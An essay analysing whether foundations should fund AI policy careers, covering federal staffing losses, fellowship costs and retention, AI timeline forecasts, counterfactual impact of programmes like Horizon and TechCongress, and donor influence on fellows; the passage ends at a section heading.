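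These figures are weaker evidence for policy fellowships than they first appear. Most of the people who left ran computer systems, and someone who maintains a payroll database may know nothing about regulating AI. None of the figures cover Congress. Founders Pledge, which advises entrepreneurs on their giving, recommends Horizon partly on the ground that less than 1 per cent of new AI PhDs enter government. But a low share does not prove a shortage, since a government might need only a few dozen of them. The government also chose to make many of these cuts. Its chief information officer, Greg Barbaccia, told Nextgov/FCW that disruption "is not intrinsically a bad thing". Agencies that wanted fewer experts may not listen to the ones a charity sends.

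The evidence from particular offices is better. More than 700 people left the National Institute of Standards and Technology in 2025, according to the American Institute of Physics's *FYI: Science Policy News*. A GAO audit found that the IRS had lost 63 people from its research and statistics unit and had no plan for replacing their AI skills, according to CDO Magazine's *GAO Warns IRS Lacks AI Talent and Strategy Amid Staff Cuts* (2026). Politicians and officials say much the same. Founders Pledge quotes Senator Ted Cruz as saying that Congress "doesn't know what the hell it's doing" with AI. Scott Kupor, who heads the Office of Personnel Management, told graduates of a federal technology fellowship that the government "has starved for talent", according to Robles's *U.S. Digital Corps graduates largest class of fellows yet* (2026). The shortage of technical staff is well documented. The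 shortage of AI policy staff is probably real too, but nobody has counted how many the government has or needs.

### The shortage is of people more than of ideas or money

Money is no longer scarce, at least at the largest funder. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports commitments of $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025 to technical AI safety, security and field-building. In August 2026 alone, the funder committed $352 million. The head of this work writes that there are more promising projects than people to work on them, and that Coefficient Giving's own main constraint is a lack of staff time. A year earlier, Berger and Oehlsen described a "severe talent and infrastructure bottleneck".

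Muehlhauser had the same difficulty much earlier. In 2021 he wrote that his team had struggled since about 2015 to find enough good grants to make. One reason was a shortage of suitable people, and another was that nobody knew which policies to pursue. He had spent hundreds of hours discussing this with experienced colleagues, and they could not even agree on whether faster AI progress would make a catastrophe more or less likely.

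Muehlhauser calls it "sign uncertainty" when a donor does not know whether achieving a goal would do good or harm. He gives the example of a $1 million grant that has a 40 per cent chance of producing 100 units of benefit and otherwise produces nothing. Its expected benefit is 40 units, at $25,000 each. If the grant instead has a 30 per cent chance of producing 100 units of benefit and a 10 per cent chance of doing 100 units of harm, it is just as likely to have an effect, but its expected benefit falls to 20 units, at $50,000 each. If the benefit and the harm are equally likely, the expected benefit is zero.

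This uncertainty gives funders a reason to pay for people rather than for campaigns. A campaign for a licensing law does harm if licensing turns out to be a mistake, but an official who understands AI can support whichever policy looks best at the time. Berger and Oehlsen say that uncertainty is also why they funded many grantees who disagreed with one another. This reply holds as long as the official later learns which policy is better and feels free to support it. Muehlhauser was not sure the official would learn this. He wrote that after several years of research, it was unclear whether the field had much more clarity or consensus than when it began.

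Muehlhauser was looking partly for people who shared his longtermism, the view that protecting the distant future is a moral priority. He estimated that there were a few thousand of them in the world, although most of his AI governance grants went to people who, as far as he knew, did not share it. A shortage of longtermists is a problem for a longtermist funder, but it does not show that governments lack competent staff.

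In May 2026 Coefficient Giving was short of people to give its money away. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a recruiting post for its AI teams, estimates that a new grantmaker would direct more than $30 million in the first year, and perhaps more than $100 million, much of which would otherwise wait another year. A commenter who had assessed grants for the Survival and Flourishing Fund replied that he could immediately name five organisations able to use another $10 million. If so, those organisations were short of money. A Coefficient Giving employee answered that some wanted other donors, some would use the extra money less well, and others were waiting for someone to assess them. He added that the teams could take on only so many beginners before they needed more experienced managers. The fellowships likewise have plenty of applicants but too few supervisors. The premise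 is therefore much more convincing for experienced staff than for newcomers.

### Neither the state nor the market will fill it in time

Companies pay to train people when they expect to benefit, and a company that taught a future regulator about AI would gain little unless it expected favours. AI companies offer officials free advice, but through staff whose job is to promote the company's interests. Governments have a reason to train their own staff but are slow to hire. Brookings lists long waits, especially for security clearances, along with low pay, few chances of promotion and application rules that outsiders find hard to follow. When GAO reported in June 2026, the freeze on federal hiring that began in January 2025 had no end date.

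Even so, the state has recently moved faster than the charities. Tech Force put several times as many people to work in its first year as Horizon has placed since 2022. The Pentagon is recruiting a "War Force" of young technologists for two-year terms and promises them access to policymaking (Tucker, 2026, *Pentagon recruiting new tech talent for AI implementation*). In August the Office of Personnel Management told agencies to put technology recruiting at the centre of their staffing plans and set a goal that at least a third of outside hires be at the start of their careers (Newhouse, 2026, *OPM tells agencies to put tech recruiting at the center*).

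Tech Force also shows how long the government can take to bring in new staff. By May it had hired about 200 people, but only 10 had started work. An official at the Energy Department complained that this took too long even after the programme had found recruits. Another official posted online that the legal preference for veterans had made hiring harder, and his agency then temporarily put him on leave. Max Stier, who runs the Partnership for Public Service, a nonprofit that promotes good government, told reporters he feared the new recruits would be loyalists instead of nonpartisan experts.

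More importantly, these programmes mainly hire engineers for the executive branch and do not provide senators with staff who can understand an AI bill. Foundations therefore have a clear gap to fill in Congress and a smaller one in the agencies, where they might do more by recruiting experienced policy staff than by adding junior engineers.

Free staff could also prolong the shortage. If a charity supplies a committee's AI specialist every year, the committee has less reason to ask for a permanent post. There are still too few fellows to have much effect on the federal budget, but the risk will grow if donors expand these programmes as quickly as they have expanded their other AI grants.

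### Trained people will make the decisions better

Muehlhauser, posting as lukeprog in *lukeprog's quick takes*, gives most of the credit for concrete progress on the worst AI risks to dozens of people who worked for years, mostly out of public view. His examples include chip export controls, the network of government AI safety institutes and the draft European code of practice for general-purpose AI. These people clearly contributed, but he funded some of this kind of work, so he is not a neutral judge of it. His examples also don't show whether the policies were good. In 2020 he asked whether tighter regulation in America and Europe might increase the danger by favouring countries with lower safety standards.

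An older case has clearer results. The Soviet Union had more than 27,000 nuclear weapons as it was breaking up in 1991. The Carnegie and MacArthur foundations paid for a task force on nuclear proliferation, and Carnegie's president arranged for the physicist Ash Carter and his co-authors to present its report to Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar. Nunn recalled that the report had an "astounding effect". Carter helped to draft the law that followed, and by 2013 the programme it created had eliminated more than 7,600 warheads. Muehlhauser opens his 2020 essay with this story, though he uses it only to show that governing a technology can prevent disasters. It is also good evidence that expert staff are useful, because the two senators' aides were already working on a similar plan when Carter arrived.

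Expertise can matter even when everyone agrees on the aim of a policy. In October 2022 the Commerce Department restricted sales of AI chips to China if the chips exceeded certain limits, including one on how fast they exchange data. Nvidia made a version for China that exchanged data more slowly, so the department rewrote the rule a year later. A technically trained official is more likely to anticipate a workaround like this, though the rule's drafters did have technical advice.

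An official can know how chips work without knowing how much economic growth to give up for safety, and a clever aide can find better arguments for a bad decision as easily as for a good one. The aide may also have little influence. Technologists told Brookings that their success depended heavily on having a supervisor who would let them experiment. It is very plausible that trained staff make fewer technical mistakes. The stronger claim, that they make a catastrophe less likely, needs evidence on what fellows do after their placements, which few programmes have measured.

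### Their careers will mature soon enough to matter

In 2021 Muehlhauser advised people worried about AI to build credibility over "many years of dedicated service", so they would hold influential posts when the important decisions came. He expected the critical period, if it came before 2100, to begin between 2025 and 2060 and last two to 15 years. Under that forecast, a student had a reasonable chance of becoming senior in time.

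Some forecasters now expect much less time. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote *Q3.5 Timelines Update* on 10 November for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. They all now think a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows progress. They mean AI so capable that a company would sooner dismiss all its human researchers, even if they were the best in the world, than do without it. They also give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Their main evidence is an estimate by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as it used to, largely because AI is doing some of the work.

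In April and May, the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel of experts and superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting contests, when AI would outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming that this happens this century, the median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster said 2047, according to the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). Some of the 20-year gap comes from the different milestones, because AI could replace researchers well before it replaces every lawyer and accountant. The panel also answered before METR published its estimate and might give earlier dates now. But the two groups still disagree greatly about how soon AI will transform most work.

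The table shows how much policy experience a person would have by each date if a foundation made the grant in early 2027.

| Grant | First policy job | Experience by the end of 2027 | Experience by 2047 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undergraduate scholarship, four years from autumn | 2031 | None | 16 years |
| Doctorate, five years from autumn | 2032 | None | 15 years |
| Three-month research fellowship, then a job search | August 2027 | Four months | 20 years |
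| Horizon-style training and placement | Summer 2027 | Six months | 20 years |
| Quick placement of an experienced official | Spring 2027 | Nine months, plus earlier career | 20 years, unless retired |

If the AI Futures Project's forecast is right, a scholarship awarded now will have almost no effect on the first decisions about superhuman AI. A donor who believes the forecast should pay to place experienced people in government within months, to keep good fellows in their posts after their terms end, and to teach officials who already have authority. Horizon's AI Rapid Response Fellowship fits this plan well. Donors could also pay the living costs of specialists waiting for security clearances. They should be wary of funding multi-year training, and even a three-month research fellowship unless it leads straight to a job.

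Under the panel's timeline, a student who starts university at 18 in 2027 will be 38 in 2047, the age at which Dana first heard about the field. By then, the student will have had time to run a committee's staff or a government office. Donors who accept these dates should support degrees, doctoral research and professorships, because a generation of teachers can train many more people. These donors should also accept that some recipients will spend years in junior jobs learning how government works.

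A donor unsure between the two views can work out how valuable scholarships have to be. Suppose a dollar spent on placing an experienced person is worth one unit under either forecast, while a dollar spent on scholarships is worth nothing if the early forecast is right. If the early forecast has a 50 per cent chance of being right, a dollar spent on scholarships must be worth at least two units under the later forecast to match the placement. That threshold falls to 1.25 units if the chance is 20 per cent and rises to five if it is 80 per cent. Scholarships might meet the lower thresholds, since students are cheap to support and have long careers ahead of them. But few experienced people can move quickly, so a large donor would soon run short of good placements and should spend some of the remaining money on students.

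Forecasts also change faster than people finish degrees. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* that progress was running at about 65 per cent of the pace in their own scenario, and later raised the figure to about 75 per cent. By April, Kokotajlo had moved his forecast for AI that can replace a company's software engineers from late 2029 to mid-2028 (AI Futures Project, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026). The AI Futures Project updates its forecasts roughly every three months, so a student on a four-year degree could see about 16 revisions before graduating. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, collects other forecasters' changes of mind from November, including one new prediction of superintelligence by 2030, but also notes that many people remain sceptical. Donors should therefore avoid cancelling scholarships or promising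 ten years of funding because of a single update.

Policy careers can still be useful despite the early forecast, for two reasons. First, important decisions may continue long after AI overtakes human researchers. If the critical period began in 2027 and lasted as long as Muehlhauser guessed, it would end between 2029 and 2042, and today's fellows could be in office for much of it. Second, the forecast assumes that nobody deliberately slows AI down. Governments could do so, and well-placed officials might help to create the extra time their successors need. However, AI may soon write most of the memos on which junior staff now build their reputations. Programmes might then do better to teach people to negotiate, judge conflicting advice and take responsibility for a decision.

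Coefficient Giving is hedging: one team plans for the possibility that transformative AI arrives within a few years, while its other AI teams allow for a range of dates. According to its recruiting post, its staff now put more effort into finding founders for new projects because of shorter timelines. They have reason to hurry even if the later dates are right, because organisations need time to hire and a grant now may do more than the same grant in two years. The early forecast also does not count against the scholarships and fellowships that donors funded in 2018, because their recipients have had eight years to gain experience.

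### The Olin precedent

Grantmakers often cite the John M. Olin Foundation as an example of long-term spending on people. From the 1970s until it closed in 2005, it spent about $68 million on law and economics, a field that studies the incentives legal rules create. The money paid for student fellowships, professors' research, workshops and centres at leading law schools, including Harvard, Yale, Chicago and Stanford. Olin also supported legal scholar Henry Manne's Law and Economics Center, which began teaching economics to federal judges in 1976. By 1990 about 40 per cent of federal judges had attended its courses, and economists have since studied how the courses affected their rulings.

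The results took a long time. Manne opened his centre in 1974, Olin's largest university programmes began in the mid-1980s, and the approach was a standard part of teaching at leading law schools by the 1990s. A donor who started a similar programme in 2027 could expect its main effects between about 2037 and 2047. Those effects would come in time if the panel's dates are right, but too late to be useful if the AI Futures Project's are.

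Paying for more teachers works best when a field already has settled ideas to teach, as law and economics did before Olin funded it. Ronald Coase published his most famous paper on the subject in 1960, and Richard Posner's textbook appeared in 1973. Professors could therefore teach a method that already gave clear answers to many legal questions and that both liberals and conservatives used. AI governance, by contrast, borrows its methods from law, economics, computer science and security studies, and its leading funder has admitted that experts do not agree on what to aim for.

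Olin's director, James Piereson, also expected the work to lean in one political direction. He told the *New York Times* in 2005 that he had seen law and economics as "a way into the law schools" and thought economic analysis tended to make people more conservative. Coefficient Giving cannot make the same bet if it does not know which policies would help. Olin's beneficiaries also kept their influence for longer. A tenured professor can teach for 30 years and a federal judge serves for life, whereas a Horizon fellow needs another job after a year or two.

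Olin is also an example selected because it succeeded. The political scientist Steven Teles, who wrote a history of the conservative legal movement, found that its donors had earlier funded public-interest law firms that achieved much less. Olin shows that a foundation can change a profession by funding people over several decades, but it is weak evidence of how often this works. It is also a better model for university posts than for short government placements.

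### What else the same money could buy

Suppose a donor has $1 million. At Horizon's 2027 rates, an ordinary fellow costs $153,000 a year in salary, benefits and allowances. The money could support six fellows for a year, with $82,000 left for selecting and training them. At the first cohort's full cost of about $191,000 per fellow, it would support five.

The same sum would pay for a small research team. Research can have more influence than a fellowship because every office in Washington can read the same report, and Carter's report may have done more than any six congressional fellows of its time. But few reports have such an effect, and his reached senators whose aides already understood the problem. Muehlhauser now advises most people who want to work out which AI policies are best to gain experience in government or a leading AI company first. Paying for training is therefore partly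 a way to pay for research on the hardest questions. Research is the better use of the money when good researchers are available and officials are waiting for an answer to a specific question, such as how to check that a country is keeping to an agreement on computing power.

Advocacy is better when a donor is confident about a policy and a decision is close, since a scholarship cannot influence a vote next spring. Muehlhauser thinks public argument may be necessary but is only a small part of the work, since people with detailed knowledge have to turn a demand into a law or standard. Advocacy also carries the greatest risk of harm if the donor is wrong, because it commits the money to one answer. An American donor who wants to fund a campaign for a bill may also have to use personal money, because foundations' lobbying grants are taxed.

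Donors could get the most value by helping the government hire permanent staff. They generally cannot pay the salaries, but they can pay for research on hiring rules, help agencies assess candidates, or support lawful campaigns for larger staff budgets. If $1 million of this work led agencies to create ten permanent AI posts that lasted ten years, taxpayers would fund 100 years of staff time, compared with six from the fellowship. The effort would need only a 6 per cent chance of success to match the fellowship in expected staff time. This comparison assumes that agencies could fill the posts with equally good people, which Tech Force's slow start makes doubtful. It also ignores the time that reform takes, so a donor who expects superhuman AI researchers in 2027 would do better to place people now. If the later dates are right, donors should put much more money into helping the government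 hire for itself.

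## How much difference the funding makes to who enters the field

A training programme can count how many people it placed in policy jobs and how many stayed, but it is much harder to find out how many would have entered the field without it. The counterfactual effect is the difference between what happened with the funding and what would have happened without it. Suppose a fellowship takes 20 people, and 18 of them work in policy a year later. The fellowship can truthfully report all 18, but if 14 of the 20 would have been working in policy anyway, it added four people to the field.

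The case for funding these careers assumes that neither the state nor the market would supply the same people in time, so it depends on how much the funding changes who enters the field and when. However, almost everything AI policy programmes publish is about placement and retention.

### People placed and people who stayed

Horizon says it had moved more than 150 people into policy by the end of 2025. Just over 80 were Horizon fellows, and the rest presumably came through its other programmes, which include workshops and career advice. Horizon may therefore be counting someone it advised on applications the same as someone whose salary it paid for a year.

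Adding up several programmes' totals also counts some people more than once. Dana took a BlueDot course, joined Horizon's Accelerator, held a GovAI fellowship and received a grant from Coefficient Giving before RAND hired her, so four organisations could each count her as a success. *Where do AI safety fellows go?*, an analysis of 647 alumni of nine AI safety and governance fellowships, found that 139, or 21.5 per cent, had done at least one other fellowship. Among Talos alumni, the figure was 32 per cent.

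Over 90 per cent of Horizon's alumni moved into full-time jobs in policy and government after the fellowship, according to a notice that Binghamton University relayed in July 2026. The notice does not give how long they stayed. An earlier advert from the Horizon Institute for Public Service gives the same share for its "dozens of alumni", a small enough group that a few departures could change the figure noticeably. The share was still 100 per cent when Founders Pledge evaluated Horizon, after it had placed about 50 fellows.

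Other programmes define staying differently. The table compares Horizon with GovAI, TechCongress and the U.S. Digital Corps, a government-run fellowship for early-career technologists. The TechCongress entry comes from its *From Fellows to Staffers* (2025) and its post about a 2025 conference, and the Digital Corps entry comes from its *Celebrating largest ever Digital Corps graduating cohort*.

| Programme | Share who stayed | What counts as staying | Date |
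|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon | Over 90% | A full-time job in policy or government after the fellowship | 2026 |
| U.S. Digital Corps | 87% | A full-time government job on graduating | 2026 |
| TechCongress | About 67% | Work in the public sector or for social impact | 2025 |
| GovAI | About 60% | A longer-term job in AI governance a year later | 2025 |
| TechCongress | 27% (35 of 130) | A full-time job on the staff of Congress | 2025 |

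TechCongress's two figures are 40 points apart because one covers only Congress. GovAI sets a stricter test than Horizon, since it waits a year and leaves out temporary jobs. Most of GovAI's other alumni were in graduate school, in temporary roles or in other fields, including technical AI safety. Horizon's figure might fall to a similar level under GovAI's definition, but nobody outside Horizon can check.

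All of these programmes report on their own alumni, and people who have left a field are harder to find. *Where do AI safety fellows go?* used LinkedIn profiles to avoid relying on the programmes, and estimated that about 80 per cent of alumni still worked in AI safety. But it covered only a third to a half of all alumni, because the rest did not list their fellowship. If none of the missing people had stayed, the true share would be between 27 and 40 per cent. That extreme is very unlikely, but people who have left AI are probably less likely to list an AI fellowship.

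One would also expect high retention from any programme that chooses a few people from thousands of applicants. The people chosen wanted this career enough to write essays and sit work tests, and the selectors judged them likely to succeed. Many would have kept trying after a rejection.

### What people say influenced them

Coefficient Giving has tried to estimate how much difference the funding makes by asking people what shaped their careers. Rose's *Introduction & Takeaways* describes the first survey, which ran from September to November 2020. Most of the roughly 200 respondents were people whom the funder or its advisers already knew and expected to do especially valuable work. The survey asked what had most increased the good they expected to do. On one measure, respondents gave about 40 per cent of the credit to organisations, 30 per cent to particular people, 15 per cent to books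 and other writing, and 10 per cent to meetup groups and discussion platforms.

Rose acknowledges that the sample consists mainly of success stories, so it misses people whom the same organisations put off. Rose also notes that most of the influences date from 2015 to 2018, before Horizon existed.

The second survey, in 2023, had 329 respondents, including staff at AI companies and policy organisations and promising people early in their careers. It asked them to list their four most important influences without suggesting any. Asya reports in *The case for AI safety capacity building work* that 60 per cent named a programme or organisation that the funder's capacity-building team was supporting. The most common were university groups (25 per cent), the careers organisation 80,000 Hours (20 per cent) and effective altruism conferences (12 per cent). Asya works on that team, which ran the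 survey partly to evaluate its own grants. Some respondents probably worked for organisations that the funder supports, which would give them a reason to answer favourably.

Neither Horizon nor GovAI appears in the published list of common answers. Horizon had barely started placing fellows by 2023, and many respondents were not in policy. The survey is therefore better evidence of how people came to worry about AI than of how they got jobs in government.

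The choice of respondents can change the result a great deal. In a 2022 survey by 80,000 Hours of its own users, 61 per cent said it had influenced their career plans more than any other effective altruism resource. A year later, 20 per cent of respondents to the funder's survey put it among their top four influences. The questions differed, but people who use a careers service are more likely to credit it.

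An influence can also be important without being necessary. A student who first heard about AI policy at a university group might have heard about it from a podcast a year later. One grantmaker whom Asya quotes had a career grant from Coefficient Giving and a GovAI fellowship, and considered both very important. But the grantmaker "probably would've eventually found" a way into AI governance work "regardless", only more slowly. The time saved could matter a lot if the most important decisions about AI will be made soon.

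Interviews have the same weakness. Founders Pledge spoke to several current and former Horizon fellows, who all felt that the programme had meaningfully affected their decision to enter public service, but it still concluded that it was too early to judge the effect on their careers with confidence. MATS (2026) treats its survey of 123 alumni as an upper bound on the programme's effect, because satisfied alumni are more likely to reply.

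### The cost of one additional person

A donor who knew the counterfactual effect could work out the price of adding one person to the field:

**cost per additional person = cost per fellow ÷ (share in the field with the programme − share in the field without it)**

For Horizon's 2026 cohort, Opportunity Desk (2025) lists a salary of $113,000, $15,000 for health care, $3,000 for professional development and up to $3,000 for moving to Washington. Each fellow therefore costs about $134,000 a year in direct spending. If 90 per cent of fellows stay in policy and 30 per cent would have entered anyway, the fellowship adds 60 people to the field for every 100 it funds, at a direct cost of about $223,000 per person added ($134,000 ÷ 0.6).

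| Would have entered anyway | Additional people per 100 fellows | Cost per additional person |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 60 | $223,000 |
| 50% | 40 | $335,000 |
| 70% | 20 | $670,000 |
| 85% | 5 | $2,680,000 |

These figures leave out overheads such as recruiting, training and Horizon's own staff. With overheads included, the first cohort cost about $191,000 per fellow. That would be roughly $320,000 for each additional person entering the field if 30 per cent of fellows would have entered anyway, and $960,000 if 70 per cent would have. A second year would nearly double the direct cost.

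The cost per additional person depends much more on the share who would have entered the field anyway, which is unknown, than on anything programmes publish. If that share is 30 per cent, raising retention from 90 to 95 per cent saves only about $17,000 per additional person. If the share is 70 per cent instead of 30, the cost triples.

A programme that judges itself by the share of its fellows who stay in policy has a reason to prefer applicants who would probably have entered the field anyway. An applicant with a policy degree, a former senator as a referee and two other offers will almost certainly stay, but she would almost certainly have entered without the fellowship. An engineer who has never met a congressional aide is a riskier choice because she may go back to industry, yet she is more likely to be someone who would not have entered the field without the funding.

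TechCongress seems to favour people like the engineer. Khan (2026), in *11 Years of TechCongress Recruitment & Selections*, writes that many of its fellows arrive with no government experience, and that the programme aims to change the course of someone's career. Its retention in Congress may look low next to Horizon's figure even if its counterfactual effect is just as large, and the published numbers aren't enough to tell.

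### Comparing fellows with people who just missed out

The best way to measure how much difference a fellowship makes is to compare fellows with similar people who did not get one. One method, which economists call a regression discontinuity design, compares applicants just above and just below the cut-off. If a programme accepts everyone who scores 80 or more, someone with 79 is probably about as able and keen as someone with 81. The programme can check what share of each group works in policy a few years later, and the difference is a fair estimate of the fellowship's effect on people near the cut-off. This does not show the effect on the very best applicants, who may have needed the fellowship least, but a donor who pays for more places would be funding people near the cut-off.

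The other method is a lottery. Selectors accept the applicants they are sure about, reject those they are sure are unsuitable, and draw lots for the remaining places among candidates they consider equal. Because chance decides, the winners and losers should not differ systematically in talent or motivation. Luck already decides many of these places, which weakens the objection that a lottery would turn away good people at random.

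The closest thing to such a study is from outside AI. Linos, Sciepura and Wall (2025), in *Getting Your Foot in the Door*, followed 2,141 fellows and finalists from four American public-service fellowships, including the federal government's Presidential Management Fellows programme. The finalists reached the last stage of selection but did not receive an offer or a placement. The researchers used public professional profiles to trace each person's work for up to ten years before they applied and nine years after.

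They then compared the change in each group's employment, a method known as difference-in-differences. Suppose the share working in government rose from 20 per cent before applying to 70 per cent afterwards among fellows, and from 25 to 45 per cent among finalists. The estimated effect would be the 50-point rise minus the 20-point rise, or 30 percentage points. This method removes the effect of any lasting difference between the groups, such as a stronger taste for public service.

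Those percentages are invented, but the study did find a gap of 30 points in the year after the fellowship. The gap later narrowed but was still statistically significant eight years after the fellowship began. However, 57 per cent of the finalists also worked in government at some point, so a programme that took credit for every fellow in government would be counting many who could have got there without it.

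If Horizon had the same 30-point effect, the direct cost would be about $447,000 per additional person. The fellowship might also lead people who would have served anyway to stay in government longer. If the gap shrank evenly from 30 points to 10 over eight years, each fellow would work in government for 1.6 more years on average, at about $84,000 per additional year.

Horizon's effect could be larger than the one found in the study, because AI specialists have well-paid alternatives and fewer of them may enter government without help. It could also be smaller. Sciepura, Wall and Linos (2025), in the journal version of the study, describe the fellowships as routes for early-career professionals, and people a decade older may already have the contacts to get in. Some fellows in the study could also move straight into a permanent job at their agency, which a Horizon fellow at a think tank cannot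 do. Finalists without a placement may have included people who had already taken a private job, which would exaggerate the effect found in the study.

The effect may also have changed since then. Linos told Harvard Kennedy School that the main barrier to entering government seems to be access, since these fellowships attract many more applicants than they can take. The Trump administration has dismantled the Presidential Management Fellows programme, closing one public route into government. A private fellowship probably matters more when there are fewer alternatives, although the new Tech Force gives engineers another route.

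No AI policy fellowship appears to have published a comparison like this one. *Where do AI safety fellows go?* lists the counterfactual effect as an open question and reports that several fellowship leaders badly want an answer. GovAI has just built its first comprehensive database of alumni careers. To make the comparison, it would also need the same records for rejected finalists, and it should have many of them.

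MATS already has most of what it needs to estimate how much difference its programme makes to who enters the field. About 2,200 people applied for its summer 2026 cohort, which included tracks in policy and technical governance. Mentors ranked the applicants who reached the last stage, made about 120 offers and put lower-ranked candidates on a waiting list. MATS could compare the lowest-ranked applicant each group of mentors accepted with the highest-ranked one they didn't, and check what both are doing in 2028. It would have to count separately anyone who later got a place from the waiting list.

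Small numbers are a more serious obstacle than missing records. A lottery needs about 60 winners and 60 losers to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference between 90 and 70 per cent, and about 200 of each for a difference between 90 and 80 per cent. Horizon has 35 fellows in 2026, so even if it filled every place by lottery, it would take two years to detect the larger difference and almost six to detect the smaller one. UKRI (2024), Britain's national research funder, evaluated a pilot of social science policy fellowships that had only 24 fellows. Several AI programmes would probably have to pool their results.

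The comparison can also mislead a donor who pays for most of the field. Someone who narrowly misses Horizon may get into GovAI or IAPS instead. Horizon's measured effect would then be small, because the rejected applicant entered policy anyway. But Coefficient Giving may have paid for that fellowship too. Each programme could seem to make little difference even if very few of these people would have entered the field without foundation money. To estimate the effect of the funding as a whole, the study would have to separate rejected applicants who later used another funded programme from those who got in by themselves.

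### Who would have had the job

A fellow who would never have entered policy without the programme may still not add to the number of people working in it, because she may take a job that an equally good candidate would have taken. The four-fellowship study compares individuals, so it cannot detect this displacement.

Displacement is probably rare during a placement, because the charity pays the salary and the office could seldom have afforded a specialist itself. But it can happen. *TechCongress and Public Interest Technology* (Shorr, 2018) describes a fellow whose closest colleague left after two months. The office had the fellow do the colleague's job until it found a replacement, and it might have found one sooner without the free help.

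The risk that a fellow takes a job someone else would have done is greater once the fellowship ends. In 2025 five TechCongress fellows took permanent jobs in Congress. One became a legislative assistant to Representative Jan Schakowsky, covering labour, trade, manufacturing, telecommunications and new technologies. Someone else would almost certainly have held that post otherwise, since it has so many ordinary duties. Another became a technical policy adviser to the Senate's homeland security committee, which sounds more like a job the committee would not have created without a suitable candidate. Job titles alone are not enough to establish whether either post would have existed without the fellow.

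The cost per additional person is higher if the additional people displace other candidates. If half of them take jobs that equally good candidates would have held, the cost doubles, from $223,000 to $447,000 on the more favourable assumption and from $670,000 to $1.34 million on the less favourable one. The doubled figures are too high if the fellow does the job better than the other candidate would have, or if the other candidate finds a different job in AI policy. Displacement is more likely in junior research posts than in the management posts that employers struggle to fill.

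The difference a fellowship makes also depends on how it helps its alumni. In the MATS survey, 32 respondents credited the programme with improving their skills, 30 with strengthening their CV, 24 with professional connections and 21 with a reference from a mentor. Better skills make someone more useful in any job. A stronger CV or a reference may only move them ahead of another applicant, although it can also help an employer spot talent it would have missed.

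TechCongress hopes to avoid displacement by persuading Congress to create new posts. Shorr found that TechCongress considered it the clearest success when an office kept its fellow as permanent staff, as the offices of Senators Ron Wyden and Brian Schatz had already done. A better test would be whether the office still employs a technologist after the fellow leaves.

### Whether the fellow changed any policy

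Even when funding adds both a person and a job to the field, the fellow may have no effect on policy. TechCongress' *Our Impact* credits its fellows with helping to organise a Senate hearing with Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, helping to draft a House report on technology monopolies, and "driving enactment" of the Uyghur Forced Labor Prevention Act. The fellows may well have worked hard on all three, but senators already had good reason to question Altman after ChatGPT's release, and the Uyghur law passed the Senate unanimously in 2021. The list doesn't show whether fellows' work led to better questions at the hearing or fewer loopholes in the law.

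Of the ten fellows Shorr interviewed for his evaluation, seven had worked on letters from members of Congress to agencies or companies, six on hearings and only two on bills. Fellows and their supervisors thought technical knowledge was especially useful in meetings with lobbyists, where a fellow could recognise a false claim about how a product worked. One fellow phoned other offices to talk them out of technology proposals he or she considered misguided, sometimes successfully. This kind of influence could be very valuable, but it leaves almost no public record.

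The evaluation was not meant to establish whether Congress would have acted differently. Shorr did not set out to judge performance, interviewed only fellows and seven of their supervisors, and had no comparison group. One fellow doubted that technical expertise explained their success and attributed it to being "an activist more than a technologist". If that is right, an experienced campaigner without a computing degree might have achieved as much in the same job.

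Horizon is well placed to run a better test, because most of its fellows get offers from several offices. It could compare the offices that got a fellow with those the same fellow turned down. Two years later, it could check whether each office had hired a technologist with its own money, which would help measure displacement. Independent experts could also grade the AI bills, amendments and hearing questions from both groups without knowing which offices had hosted a fellow. Fellows choose their hosts, so the two groups would not be perfectly alike, and an office that was turned down might host a TechCongress fellow instead. But the comparison would cost little, since Horizon already knows which offices made offers.

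## Whether privately funded staff can be independent

A fellow in a senator's office takes instructions from the office, but a donor-funded charity pays her salary. If she helps write an AI bill, the donors may have influenced it without anyone breaking the rules on placements. A practical test of her independence is whether she could give advice that offends her funders, or costs them money, without risking her pay or her next job.

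### Four ways a donor could influence policy

The crudest way for a donor to compromise a fellow's independence is to tell her, or the charity that pays her, to push for a particular clause. Emails, meeting notes, grant conditions or a fellow's reports to her funder on her office's plans would prove it. This would be difficult at Horizon, because the host assigns and supervises the fellow's work. Horizon's founder, Remco Zwetsloot, also told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that it refuses money from donors who want to use the fellowship to influence specific policy outcomes.

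A donor doesn't need to give fellows instructions if the selection process favours people who already agree with it. Suppose 2,000 people apply for a fellowship and half of them think catastrophic risk should come before other AI problems, as the donor does. If the selectors accept 3 per cent of that half and 1 per cent of the rest, they will choose 30 fellows who put catastrophic risk first and 10 who don't. Even if all 40 are free to say exactly what they think, most will share the donor's view. This can happen without anyone asking about ideology, for example if the selectors trust referees from one community. A charity could detect it by surveying applicants' views before selection, hiding the answers from the selectors, and then comparing acceptance rates between similarly qualified applicants with different views.

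Training can change what fellows believe and whom they ask for advice. A charity could measure the change in beliefs by asking fellows the same questions before and after the course, and comparing their answers with those of people accepted for the following year. Changes in whom they consult are harder to trace. Matsakis (2023), in *The new think tanks influencing AI policy in Washington*, reported that Open Philanthropy had also funded the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, and the organisation behind IAPS. A Senate fellow who needs an expert quickly might call someone at either place without thinking about who pays them. Comparing the people her office consulted before and after she arrived would show whether its advisers had changed.

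Gratitude is the hardest to observe, and it is hard to separate from worry about the next job. Dana lived on $32,000 from Coefficient Giving while she looked for work. She might hesitate to publish a paper attacking a policy the funder favours, especially if her RAND contract were ending and she might need another grant. One could compare fellows who have already accepted permanent government jobs with similar fellows who are still looking. If those still looking agreed with the funder more often, dependence would be a likely explanation.

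### The 2023 controversy

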